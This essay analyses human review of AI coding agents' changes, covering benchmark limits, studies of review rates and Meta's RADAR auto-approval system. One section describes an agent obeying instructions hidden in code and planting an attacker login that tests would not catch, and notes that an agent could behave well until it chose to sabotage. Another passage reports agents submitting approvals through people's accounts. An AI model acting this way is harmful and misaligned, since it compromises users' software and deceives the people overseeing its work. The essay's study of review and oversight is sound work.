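High scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that code is secure. Tests normally check that a program does what its users want, and they may not cover the ways an attacker could make it do something else. Maintainers can also miss vulnerabilities in code they approve. While auditing the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a vulnerability in code that a project had already merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. This is a reason to use agents to look for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that agents avoid creating them. FrontierCode 2.0 includes security patches among its tasks, but the overall score combines them with all the other tasks, so a model could gain several points without writing safer code.

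Code can work correctly and still be hard to change, as one of the original FrontierCode tasks shows. The agent had to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the same place. Users see the same text either way, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the model failed the task.

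A tester who only runs the program can't find this fault, because the program still works. A colleague who reads the change might find it, and so might an AI reviewer that knows what to look for. One such shortcut is a small nuisance, but if an agent leaves a shortcut in one of every twenty changes and a team merges 1,000 of its changes a week, the program gains 50 shortcuts a week. Each could cause the next person or agent who edits that code to make a mistake.

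FrontierCode can catch shortcuts that a maintainer anticipated, but it grades each change separately, so it can't measure the combined effect of many changes. Measuring that would require agents to keep extending their own earlier code. Ding notes that such chains of tasks are harder to grade fairly because they introduce their own inconsistencies between what the descriptions ask for and what the tests require. The higher scores for single changes are encouraging, since they include some credit for design and readability, but a program can become hard to maintain even if every change looked acceptable when it was made.

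### Why a good average is not enough

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still cause larger losses. Suppose agent A introduces 20 serious faults in 1,000 changes and each costs $5,000, for a total of $100,000. Agent B introduces only five in the same number of changes. Four of them cost $5,000 each, but the fifth corrupts payment records and costs $500,000, for a total of $520,000. Agent B would still score higher on any benchmark that counts successes.

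Benchmarks are also too small to detect rare faults. If an agent solved all 500 problems in a flawless version of SWE-bench Verified without a serious fault, its true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 0.6 percent, by the same statistics as before. For an ordinary change in the earlier example, review would then save at most $9 on average, less than the $50 it costs. A perfect score would therefore be a good reason to stop reading such changes, as long as the team's work resembles the benchmark's. In a payment system, where a fault costs $500,000, review could still save up to $900 per change. No agent is near a perfect score on FrontierCode 2.0, but many of the failures it counts, like the split warnings, are not serious faults in this sense. The rate of serious faults could therefore be far below the failure rate, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

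Faults in AI-written code can also be hard to see. Cognition added its thoroughness criteria to catch solutions that seem to do what the prompt asks but leave or introduce serious flaws. For example, when a user reports that the bill-splitting function has lost a cent, an agent might correct the function, add a test and describe the fix clearly, but leave alone another function that rounds down in the same way when dividing tips among waiters. A reviewer sees only the changed lines, which are correct, and has to know about the other function or search for it to notice the omission. People forget such things too, but a hurried human author often leaves other signs of haste, such as a missing test, that put a reviewer on guard. An agent can produce a tidy change without having looked at the rest of the program.

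### Deliberate harm

All the faults described so far were accidents. An agent could also do harm on purpose, for example by obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in the code it reads. It might fix the reported bug and, in the same change, add a way for the attacker to log in. Tests like those in SWE-bench Verified would probably still pass, because they check that the bug is gone and that everything else works, and the extra login breaks nothing.

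Better benchmark scores don't protect against deliberately planted malicious code. A more capable agent makes fewer accidental mistakes, but if it tries to plant malicious code, it can also hide it better. A long run of good changes is also weaker evidence against deliberate harm than against accidental mistakes, since an agent could write sound code until it had a reason not to. Human review isn't a complete safeguard either, because reviewers sometimes miss even security holes that nobody has tried to hide.

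## What the records show about human review so far

When someone proposes a change on GitHub, the site records which account opened it, who commented on, approved and merged it, and when. It doesn't record whether anyone read the code. Researchers therefore have to use a proxy for reading, such as an approval or a comment, and their results depend heavily on which one they choose. *Habituation at the Gate*, from the summer of 2026, found that reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less as they gained experience. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), from the same summer, found that projects had begun to review agents' changes more often. Both findings can be right, because a project can review more changes while examining each one less carefully. The evidence has to be judged separately for the share of changes that colleagues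 review, for how closely they read, and for changes that only the developer who prompted the agent has read.

### How many changes people review

Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and had received changes from both agents and people. They retrieved the histories of 2,860, which contained more than two and a half million changes. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 percent, close to the steady 14 percent for changes written by people. Among projects with agents' changes, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34 percent in May 2025 to 13 percent in February 2026.

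Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to merge without review. Among those that merged some work this way, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with only 25 percent of their bug fixes. This fits the survey results in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), where 239 practitioners were asked about their reviewing. They said they decide how much effort an agent's change deserves by looking at its scope, its stated reason, the evidence that it works and whether a person will take responsibility for it.

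The 12 percent figure pools all changes, so projects with more changes count for more. When Agarwal and colleagues gave every project equal weight and averaged over the whole period, 34.5 percent of agents' changes and 30.5 percent of people's had no human review. The early months, when most agents' changes went unreviewed, explain some of the difference, and the weighting probably explains much of the rest. For example, if one project merges 990 changes and reviews them all, while another merges 10 and reviews none, 1 percent of all changes are unreviewed, but the average of the two projects' rates is 50 percent.

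These figures also count a change as reviewed if the only human in the discussion was its own author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* uses a stricter test, a formal review by a human other than the author, and finds the opposite trend. In its 42 busy AI research projects, the share of changes that passed this test fell as signs of AI use increased. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the share dropped below 30 percent. It fell less, to a median of 40 percent, in a fixed group of active projects, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects the data covered. AI-written changes typically passed at a rate 8.1 percentage points lower than other changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

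The measured rate of human review can depend more on which projects are studied than on whether an agent wrote the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes written by agents in projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61 percent, comments only from AI reviewers for 23 percent, and human participation in the remaining 16 percent. For some of the projects, the study also had a sample of changes written by people. In that group, people reviewed or commented on 30.1 percent of all the agents' changes and 30.8 percent of all the changes written by people. By subtraction, the rate for agents' changes in the other projects was only about 10 percent. People may rarely review changes in those projects, whoever writes them.

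People's own changes often skip approval too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's changes in five projects, where almost all the agents' changes came from Cognition's Devin. Someone other than the author approved 35 percent of the agents' changes and 53 percent of the people's. But agents' changes were less likely to be merged without that approval. When nobody else had approved a change, the projects merged 12 percent of those written by agents and 61 percent of those written by people. People usually merged these changes themselves. In one project, Airbyte, they merged 136 of the 145 changes they had written that nobody else had approved.

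All of these studies cover public projects. For companies, the main source is Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data up to March 2026 from the work-tracking and code-hosting systems of 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use to the two with the most. The number of changes merged without review was 31.3 percent higher in the quarters with the most AI use.

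That number is hard to interpret because Faros doesn't give the starting level. An increase from 2 to 2.6 percent of changes would matter much less than one from 20 to 26 percent. If the figure is a count of changes and not a share, some of the increase comes from more merging. Merges per developer rose 16.2 percent, so the unreviewed share would have grown by only about 13 percent. But Faros counts a change as reviewed even if only an AI reviewed it. AI reviewers covered 25 percent of changes, up from none in Faros's previous dataset, so the share with no human review may have grown by more than 31.3 percent.

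Faros sells engineering analytics, and its report includes any measure with a statistically significant result and data from at least six companies. Some of its figures are hard to reconcile. Incidents per merged change rose 243 percent while monthly incidents rose only 58 percent. That would normally mean teams merged far fewer changes, but Faros reports that they merged more. The measures may come from different sets of teams. The direction of the 31.3 percent figure is believable, but its size is unreliable.

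The falling rate that Agarwal and colleagues found for agents and the rising rate that Faros found for whole teams also come from largely separate groups of changes. In Faros's company data, agents acting on their own opened less than 1 percent of changes. Developers in these companies mostly prompt an agent and submit the result under their own names. Agarwal and colleagues identified agents from account names, branch names and similar signs, so they would have counted many such changes as human-written.

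A more recent survey suggests that reviewing is still normal in companies. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI reviewer and so had little reason to exaggerate this number, but respondents may have described their team's policy more than its practice. "Most or all" also allows for some unreviewed code, so the result is compatible with the increase that Faros found.

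In late 2026, people were still reviewing most AI-written code in many companies, and agents' changes on public GitHub had become much less likely to be merged with no human involved. But colleagues probably review a smaller share of all changes where AI use is heaviest. Nobody has a good estimate of how much smaller, partly because the records leave out some reviews.

### Reviews that leave no record

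Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool called Delta that lets developers work without pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes the process. A developer makes a change in a conversation with an agent. A colleague who wants to review it opens a branch of that conversation with a separate working copy of the code, asks the agent to explain or revise something, and leaves comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. Then they merge the result. Even if the colleague read every line, GitHub has no comment or approval recording the review. Zed has turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, to which 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026.

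Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and a colleague reads each one. The team moves 30 of these reviews into conversations with an agent but still opens a pull request for every change, because its release system needs one. A researcher who looks for comments and approvals will find that the unreviewed share has risen from 0 to 30 percent, even though a colleague still reads every change. Treude and Baltes point out that Faros's figure could rise this way even if people reviewed every change. If the team stops opening pull requests altogether, the team disappears from the data. The remaining sample consists of teams that still use pull requests, and they may review differently.

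This is unlikely to explain much of the trend so far. Treude and Baltes looked at proposals from 31 organisations and individuals, and only Zed reported using a replacement for pull requests. Their collection isn't a representative sample, but a common practice would probably have appeared in it more often. More often, a developer privately reads what an agent wrote before opening a pull request. The records don't include that reading either, but it is the author's own check rather than a colleague's review.

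Older gaps in the data matter more for now. Duma and colleagues counted every change without comments as unreviewed because they couldn't tell which ones a colleague had read and silently approved. This makes human review look rarer than it is. Records can also make it look more common. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents submitted approvals through people's accounts. The company used those approvals as evidence that it was following its rules, and a count of them would have included human reviews that never happened.

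Comparisons with human-written changes have another weakness, because software made many of the changes counted as human. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined 349,156 changes to files that describe servers and networks. Ordinary automation, such as programs that update version numbers, had opened about a third of the changes that GitHub's data attributed to people. Agents whose involvement the data didn't disclose accounted for about another 8 percent, and these undisclosed agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. Most researchers try to filter out ordinary automation, but undisclosed agents are harder to find. If reviewers treat those agents' changes differently, the steady 14 percent for people in Agarwal and colleagues' data partly reflects how reviewers treat agents.

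### How closely people read

*Habituation at the Gate* is the most direct study of whether reviewers become less careful. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes made by agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Approvals rose from 27.9 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less approving.

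In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of agents' changes and 37.8 percent of changes written by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1 percent, while the rate for agents' changes had risen to about 10 points above that, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. The comparison is between groups, not within individual reviewers, but it suggests that something about agents' changes, or how people saw them, was different by the summer.

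The simplest explanation is that the agents got better. The study did not measure the quality of their code, and its researchers acknowledge that the agents were updated during 2025 and that approving more of their work may have been reasonable. The researchers still favour habituation, because people who approved more also commented less. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed the same wrote about as many as before.

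But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change, so the rise in approvals may explain the fall in comments. If approvals never came with comments, the other reviews averaged 1.40 comments each in the first tenth (1.01 divided by 0.721) and 1.37 in the last (0.79 divided by 0.576), which is almost no change. Some approvals do come with comments, so this check is rough, but it shows that the 22 percent drop is weak evidence of declining attention.

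The researchers also used a statistical model to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that experience mattered more. That is hard to establish, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and half of these reviewers had done no more than about 17 reviews. The approval rate is also measured per review, not per change, so it rises if agents need fewer rounds to get a change right. Approvals clearly rose, but the study doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught fewer faults. The research on rare targets in visual search gives a reason to expect that they would.

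Its data end in July 2025, about when the unreviewed share in Agarwal and colleagues' study began its long fall. They also cover only changes that someone reviewed, which excludes most changes made by agents in mid-2025. The two trends are therefore compatible, and might even have a common cause if people who used to merge agents' work without review began to review it quickly.

Time is no better than comments as a measure of care. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the median time from opening a change to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, even as approvals rose. In Faros's data, the median time a task spent in review rose by 441.5 percent. That figure comes from teams' task boards and includes the hours when a change was waiting for someone to return to it. The wait for a first review grew by 156.6 percent, and the share of timely reviews has also fallen at Meta. Reviewers have longer queues,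 but these figures don't show that they spend longer reading.

Rahman and colleagues cite both Duma and colleagues' finding that many changes made by agents get no review and a finding that people's reviews of agents' code take 11.8 percent more rounds than their reviews of human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reported the second finding after analysing 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations between a human author and a human reviewer averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase amounts to about one extra comment in every five conversations. The two findings are compatible because a change that nobody commented on has no conversation to count.

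The count of rounds includes the agents' replies, so the extra rounds don't mean that people examined agents' code more thoroughly. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate change. The agent offered to do so, then said that it couldn't create pull requests. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code. In those, 17 percent of reviewers' opening comments were attempts to understand the change, compared with 31 percent when a person had written the code. About a third of their comments on agents' code proposed an edit without asking a question or stating a problem, nearly three times the share for human-written code. Reviewers seemed to be giving the agent instructions more than discussing its work.

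Whether agents' changes attract more discussion than people's also depends on whose comments a study counts. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that they receive more comments on average, while Agarwal and colleagues found that half of them receive none, compared with 38 percent of people's changes. Duma and colleagues' counts show how easily the answer can flip. Dividing their totals by the number of changes, for projects with both kinds, gives these averages:

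| Comments per change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.40 | 1.79 |
| Comments by people | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Comments by people, without commands to agents and other tools | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Agents' changes get a third more discussion than people's when every comment is counted. Without AI reviewers' comments and commands such as "fix the formatting", they get about 40 percent less. The last row still includes remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me". Faros doesn't separate people from AI reviewers, so its 25 percent increase in comments per change may not mean more human review.

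According to Kerner, 58 percent of respondents to the LeadDev survey said they understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understand such changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit benefits if managers believe that human reviewers are overwhelmed. The survey also can't show a decline without similar answers from earlier years, and plenty of reviewers missed details before agents existed. Still, the survey and the comment counts together make a reasonable case that people discuss agents' code less than human-written code and understand it less well. It is still uncertain whether the same reviewers are becoming less careful over time. Few companies could find out from their own data, because only 22 percent of respondents said their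 organisation tracks escaped defects.

### When only the person who prompted the agent reads the code

The clearest difference between agents' changes and people's is in who takes part. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged changes by the humans who appeared in the discussion, again giving each project equal weight:

| Humans in the discussion | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
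| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

A second person took part in about 25 percent of agents' changes (from the last two rows) and 48 percent of people's. The gap remained when the researchers compared the two kinds of change within the same project, so it doesn't come from agents being more popular in one-person projects. The share of agents' changes with a second person has grown since mid-2025, but much more slowly than the share with any human review. Most of the growth in human review came from developers looking at what their own agents had written.

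Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result reverses if the agent counts as the author. The developer who invoked it then counts as a reviewer, and 65.5 percent of agents' changes have an independent reviewer, compared with 48 percent of people's changes. Counting the developer this way is fair for catching coding mistakes but not for the other purposes of review, since the developer is still the only person who knows the code or has considered whether the change was a good idea.

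The name on a change affects how colleagues treat it. In the study of server and network files, projects merged 86.6 percent of changes by GitHub's Copilot agent when a developer submitted them, but 70.3 percent when the agent opened the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* describes fixes in crewAI, a framework for building agents, that stalled without approval when they came from a bot's account, although the same deletion of code was accepted from a person's account. Developers may submit only the better changes under their own names, which would explain some of the difference. But a developer who submits an agent's change this way probably also faces fewer questions, and the change will then appear in the records as human-written, though the developer may not have read it closely.

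Agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to figures that Treude and Baltes quote. As agents do more of the work, a smaller share of changes will have a second human reader, even if nobody's habits change. If a project went from using no agents to having them write half of its changes, that share would fall from 48 to about 37 percent at the rates in the table.

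## Reserving human attention for risky changes and for plans

If colleagues can read only some of a team's changes, they should read the ones most likely to do damage. A person or program has to pick those out first, and Monperrus's plan to let agents approve most changes depends on this step. People could instead review what comes before the code: the plan, the instructions to the agent, or the conversation in which the agent did the work. Of the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, 14 described sorting by risk, and smaller numbers proposed moving review to prompts or conversations.

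### Predicting which changes will cause an incident

Meta built its Diff Risk Score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company holds back changes because more people are using its products and fewer engineers are available to fix problems. The score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, a serious fault that affects users. Developers could use it to keep merging low-risk changes during a freeze. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that they merged more than 10,000 this way during one event in 2024, with minimal effect on users.

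Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explain how the score works. They trained a language model on past changes, each labelled with whether it had caused an incident. For a new change, the model receives the title, the author's test plan and the edited lines, and the probability it gives to the label "incident" becomes the score. They tested several models on 181,052 changes from the summer of 2023, which had caused 305 incidents. The best model ranked the changes as follows:

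| Changes flagged as riskiest | Share of incidents they caused | Share caused by all other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 88.5% | 11.5% |

This is much better than picking changes at random, but if people had read only the riskiest tenth, more than half of the incidents would have come from changes that nobody read. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the serious faults in the changes they read, as in the earlier example, reading the riskiest half would catch about 27 percent of all serious faults, compared with 30 percent for reading everything, and would take half as many reviews.

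Amazon's Prime Video has a similar model for deciding which changes can go out during live events. Historically, about 5 percent of Prime Video's changes have caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that the model flagged 78.8 percent of the risky changes in its test data, and that 92.6 percent of its flags were correct. If the test data had the same 5 percent share of risky changes, the model would flag about 42 of every 1,000 changes and clear the other 958, of which about 11, or 1.1 percent, would cause incidents. That is below the 3.3 percent threshold at which review pays for itself when a fault costs $5,000, but far above the threshold when a fault costs $500,000.

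Models like Meta's have a weakness that these figures don't show. People had reviewed the changes in the training data, so the model learned which changes go wrong in spite of review. Suppose edits to date formats often contain faults that reviewers nearly always catch. Such edits would rarely cause incidents, so the model would give them low risk scores. If the team then stopped reviewing low-scoring changes, the faults would reach users unless a test or an AI reviewer caught them. The model could learn from the new incidents, but only after they had happened.

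### How RADAR decides

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, May 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that uses the score to let some changes skip human review altogether. Over the previous year, the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change at Meta had risen by 105.9 percent and the number of changes per developer by 51 percent, so there was roughly three times as much code to review. AI agents accounted for over 80 percent of the growth in the number of changes. In some large groups, thousands of changes were waiting for a reviewer.

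RADAR first checks whether a person or a program submitted the change. It then divides programs into three groups. The first group makes the same mechanical edit everywhere by fixed rules, such as replacing an outdated function call. People vet such a program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. The second group also converts code but uses a language model, so each change needs its own check. The third is RACER, a Meta coding agent that follows prewritten instructions called runbooks, which might tell it to remove unused code or write missing tests.

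RADAR then applies eligibility rules. It sends a change to a human reviewer if the change touches open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (the US law on company financial reporting) or code that needs additional reviews. Each runbook also needs a record of no incidents, few reversals, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes over the past 60 days. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes stop any one runbook from flooding the system. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It does the same to any runbook with certain words in its name, such as "test", because it doesn't want agents to alter its testing systems unsupervised.

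A clean record is strong evidence only if the runbook has made many changes. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day can make at most 600 in 60 days. In the 2023 data, about one change in 600 caused an incident, so a runbook no safer than average would have more than a one-in-three chance of making 600 changes without an incident. Adams and colleagues don't say how many changes they require.

For changes that developers submit, RADAR also checks the author. The author must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rota, and an intern must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The change can't be a draft or have already been rejected by a colleague, and it can't contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

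The Diff Risk Score then sets a limit, which Meta expresses as a percentile. P5 lets through only the 5 percent of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20 percent and P50 the lowest half. The usual limits depend on the source:

| Source of the change | Usual risk limit | Does an AI reviewer read it? | Human involvement if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with fixed rules | None | No | People approve the program once |
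| Runbook with a strong record, on an approved list | P50 | Yes | Someone can object before the merge |
| Other runbooks and AI programs | P20 | Yes | Someone can object before the merge |
| Developer | P5 | Yes | A colleague reviews it after the merge, or nobody does |

Developers face the strictest limit, perhaps because they might change anything, whereas a runbook repeats one narrow task. The same limit applies when developers submit an agent's work under their own names. But each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so much that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone.

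The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts every edit into categories. Safe edits include removing unused code, changing formatting or comments, adding tests and restructuring code without altering its behaviour. Warning signs include a likely bug, a security hole, slower performance and complexity that would make the change hard to review. The model can approve a change only if it finds no warning signs and rates its confidence at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes rated 8 or higher turn out to be faulty, so the rating alone gives little assurance.

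A final round of ordinary automatic checks follows. If an automated change passes, RADAR waits for a set period before merging it, and a person can still reject it during that time. The delay protects users only if someone checks the change, and the paper doesn't report how often anyone objects. When a developer's change passes, the developer can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR drops the later review. Developers can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead. A change that fails at any stage gets the normal human review.

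### Three changes to the bill-splitting program

Suppose the bill-splitting program from earlier is part of a Meta product and still contains an old, unused version of the function. A RACER runbook for removing unused code deletes it. The runbook is on the approved list and has had no incidents in 60 days, and the change has a lower risk score than 88 percent of all changes, well within P50. The AI reviewer classifies the change as removing unused code, with a confidence of 9. The tests pass, nobody objects during the delay, and RADAR merges the change without any person having read it.

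Another runbook, not on the approved list, rewrites the current function so that it distributes leftover cents. The change touches several files, one of which caused an incident last year. Its risk score is higher than that of 70 percent of changes, far outside P20, so RADAR sends it to a colleague for review. If the Sarbanes–Oxley rules covered the code, RADAR would send the change to a colleague regardless of its score.

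The original three-line function is a harder case. Suppose an experienced developer adds it to a file that has never caused trouble, and the score falls just within P5. A good AI reviewer would probably notice the crash when n is zero, but it might miss the lost cent. The function would then lose cents in production, and RADAR's safety record would look as good as before, because a missing cent is unlikely to count as a production incident.

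### RADAR's results

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62 percent. It was reviewing up to 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the reversal rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues found that both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures show that Meta can merge many changes without human review and have few incidents from them. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. In the 2023 data, people had reviewed both the riskier and the safer half of the changes, and the riskier half still caused 88.5 percent of the incidents, about eight times as many as the safer half. RADAR's other filters could easily account for the rest of the gap, since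 they favour edits such as new comments and formatting, which are very unlikely to cause an incident whoever approves them.

Both rates also look slightly better for RADAR because the paper calculates them per change reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62 percent of the changes it reviewed. If all the incidents counted came from changes that RADAR merged, its incident rate per merged change would be about one thirtieth of the rate for other changes, and its reversal rate would be just over half.

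According to an awkwardly worded footnote to the results, experts examined every incident and seem to have judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But the paper doesn't give the number of incidents or identify the experts, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed one of its risk limits from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR could then approve more changes without becoming less safe. The evidence for this is thin because they report an approval rate of 60.31 percent after the change but no rate from before it. They also calculate the reversal and incident rates over all 535,290 changes, which would hide a rise after Meta relaxed the limit.

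The paper says that RADAR reduces the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100 percent. This most likely means that human-reviewed changes take 330 percent longer than changes handled by RADAR, or 4.3 times as long. A change that takes ten hours with a human reviewer would then take about 2.3 hours with RADAR, a reduction of 77 percent. If the figure instead means 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70 percent.

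They also report a 35 percent drop in the time that changes spend waiting for review and under review. Medians don't add up exactly, but this drop probably accounts for at most half of the total time saved. Simple changes need fewer revisions and might have closed sooner with a human reviewer too.

The study has several limits, most of which Adams and colleagues acknowledge. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and it adjusted the eligibility rules and the AI reviewer throughout the rollout. As RADAR took simple changes out of the queue, people may have reviewed the remaining ones differently. Some faults get fixed without anyone recording an incident, some changes are reversed only as a precaution, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a failure. The study doesn't measure whether the code stays easy to maintain. Meta also has extensive automatic testing,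 gradual releases and one shared code base with standard tools, so a company without these might get worse results from the same rules. The paper gives no exact dates and releases no data on individual changes.

A fair test would be to send a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers as well. Incidents among such changes are so rare that each half would probably need hundreds of thousands of changes, but at 25,000 a day Meta could collect enough within a few months.

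### Giving the riskiest changes more attention

If reviewers no longer read routine changes, the benefit depends on how they use the time saved. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta of 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 percent. Half went through the usual review. For the other half, a program assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and authors got a warning if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or a similar expert. They could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

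In the group with extra reviewers, comments rose by 6 percent, and authors abandoned 13 percent more changes. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk line rose by almost 10 percent. Changes took only 0.45 percent longer to go from submission to merging, but reviewers spent just 1 percent more time actively looking at them, which isn't much for an additional expert. In a second trial, the recommended experts left 10 percent more comments when a better program chose them, though the total number of comments didn't change significantly.

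None of this shows that fewer faults reached users. A lower risk score may mean that the author made the code safer, or only that the new version resembles safer code. Paraspatki and colleagues accept that the score is only a prediction and that comments are an indirect measure of quality. They could have learned more by counting incidents. In the 2023 data, the riskiest 5 percent of changes caused an incident just under 1 percent of the time. At that rate, the trial should have included about 140 incidents, enough to detect a large effect.

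### Reviewing the conversation with the agent

Even when changes are sorted by risk, the reviewer still reads edited lines and tries to work out what they do and why. Zed's Delta, which lets a team merge code without pull requests, also gives the reviewer the conversation between the developer and the agent. Sobo (2026) argues in *Replacing Pull Requests with Delta* that a reviewer who gets only the code often asks another agent to explain it, and that this second agent has to guess at decisions the author has already made. In Delta, the reviewer can ask the original agent instead.

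The conversation works like a shared document. According to Zed's *Introducing Delta* (2026), reviewers can comment on a step in the agent's plan or a passage of its reasoning as well as on the code. A colleague who joins early can therefore object to a plan before the agent carries it out. Delta stores each edit next to the messages around it. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* explains that every edit also gets a permanent identity, so people can refer to the code as it was at any moment. Lyons (2026) writes in *The Diff* that since October 2026 developers have also been able to share a session in Anthropic's Claude Code through Delta, and a teammate can take over mid-task.

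Zed's own use of Delta provides little evidence about the quality of these reviews. Zed's developers merged the 570 changes mentioned earlier within about a week, an average of 17 per developer. Sobo doesn't say how many of those changes a second person looked at, and in Delta the author decides whether to invite anyone.

Other companies keep pull requests and add a record of the agent's work. Treude and Baltes describe Entire, whose software saves the prompts, the full transcript, a list of the files touched and every tool the agent used, and links them to the resulting code. The Linux kernel and the compiler project LLVM ask only for a tag on changes made with the help of an AI tool.

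A third idea is the "prompt request", in which people review the instructions to the agent. Six of the documents proposed this, four as a replacement for reading the code and two as a step before it. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, suggests that outside contributors submit prompts, which the project's maintainers would improve and run themselves. The maintainers would then control which agent writes the code and under what conditions. But the same prompt can produce different programs, so approving a prompt gives less assurance about the resulting program than approving its code. The review-tool company Propel would still have people read the code, and would add a short structured statement of the agent's goal, limits and permissions and the evidence it should provide.

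Treude and Baltes found no test of whether any of these methods improves review. Twenty-two documents contained complaints that the reasoning behind agents' code gets lost, but none tested whether saved sessions help reviewers find faults. The methods could both help and harm review. If an agent fixes the bill-splitting function from the earlier example but overlooks the one for tips, its explanation will sound complete, and a reviewer who reads it first may not think of tips either. A list of the files the agent opened could reveal the omission, but only to a reviewer who checks the list for what is missing. Full transcripts can also be much longer than the code, which adds to the workload of reviewers who already have too much to read.

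Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that could settle some of this. Developers will review agents' changes with the code alone, with the prompt added, with a short summary of the reasons, or with the full session record. The researchers will measure how many faults the reviewers find, how many false alarms they raise, whether they accept the right changes and how long they take.

### Reviewing the plan

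The company Aviator wants people to review a written plan before an AI agent starts coding. It argues that the most important judgement is whether a change belongs in the product, and that a reviewer who is handed 500 finished lines makes that judgement too late. Under its proposal, people would approve the scope of the work and a list of acceptance criteria, and software would check the code against the list.

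The bill-splitting program shows why this could work. If the plan says only "split the bill equally among n people", a colleague might ask who pays the leftover cent. The question takes a minute to settle in a plan, but someone reading the finished code might never think to ask it. Once the plan states that the shares must add up to the bill, a simple test can catch the fault.

Critics of Aviator's first article objected that plans in ordinary language are ambiguous, and that an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If it takes "equally" to mean that everyone pays exactly the same amount, it will write a function that loses the leftover cent and a test that expects that result. Using another agent for the tests may not help, since Richter and Papadakis found that models often misread a vague task the same way every time. The code can also depart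 from the plan in ways the tests don't cover, for example by storing the diners' names when nobody asked for that.

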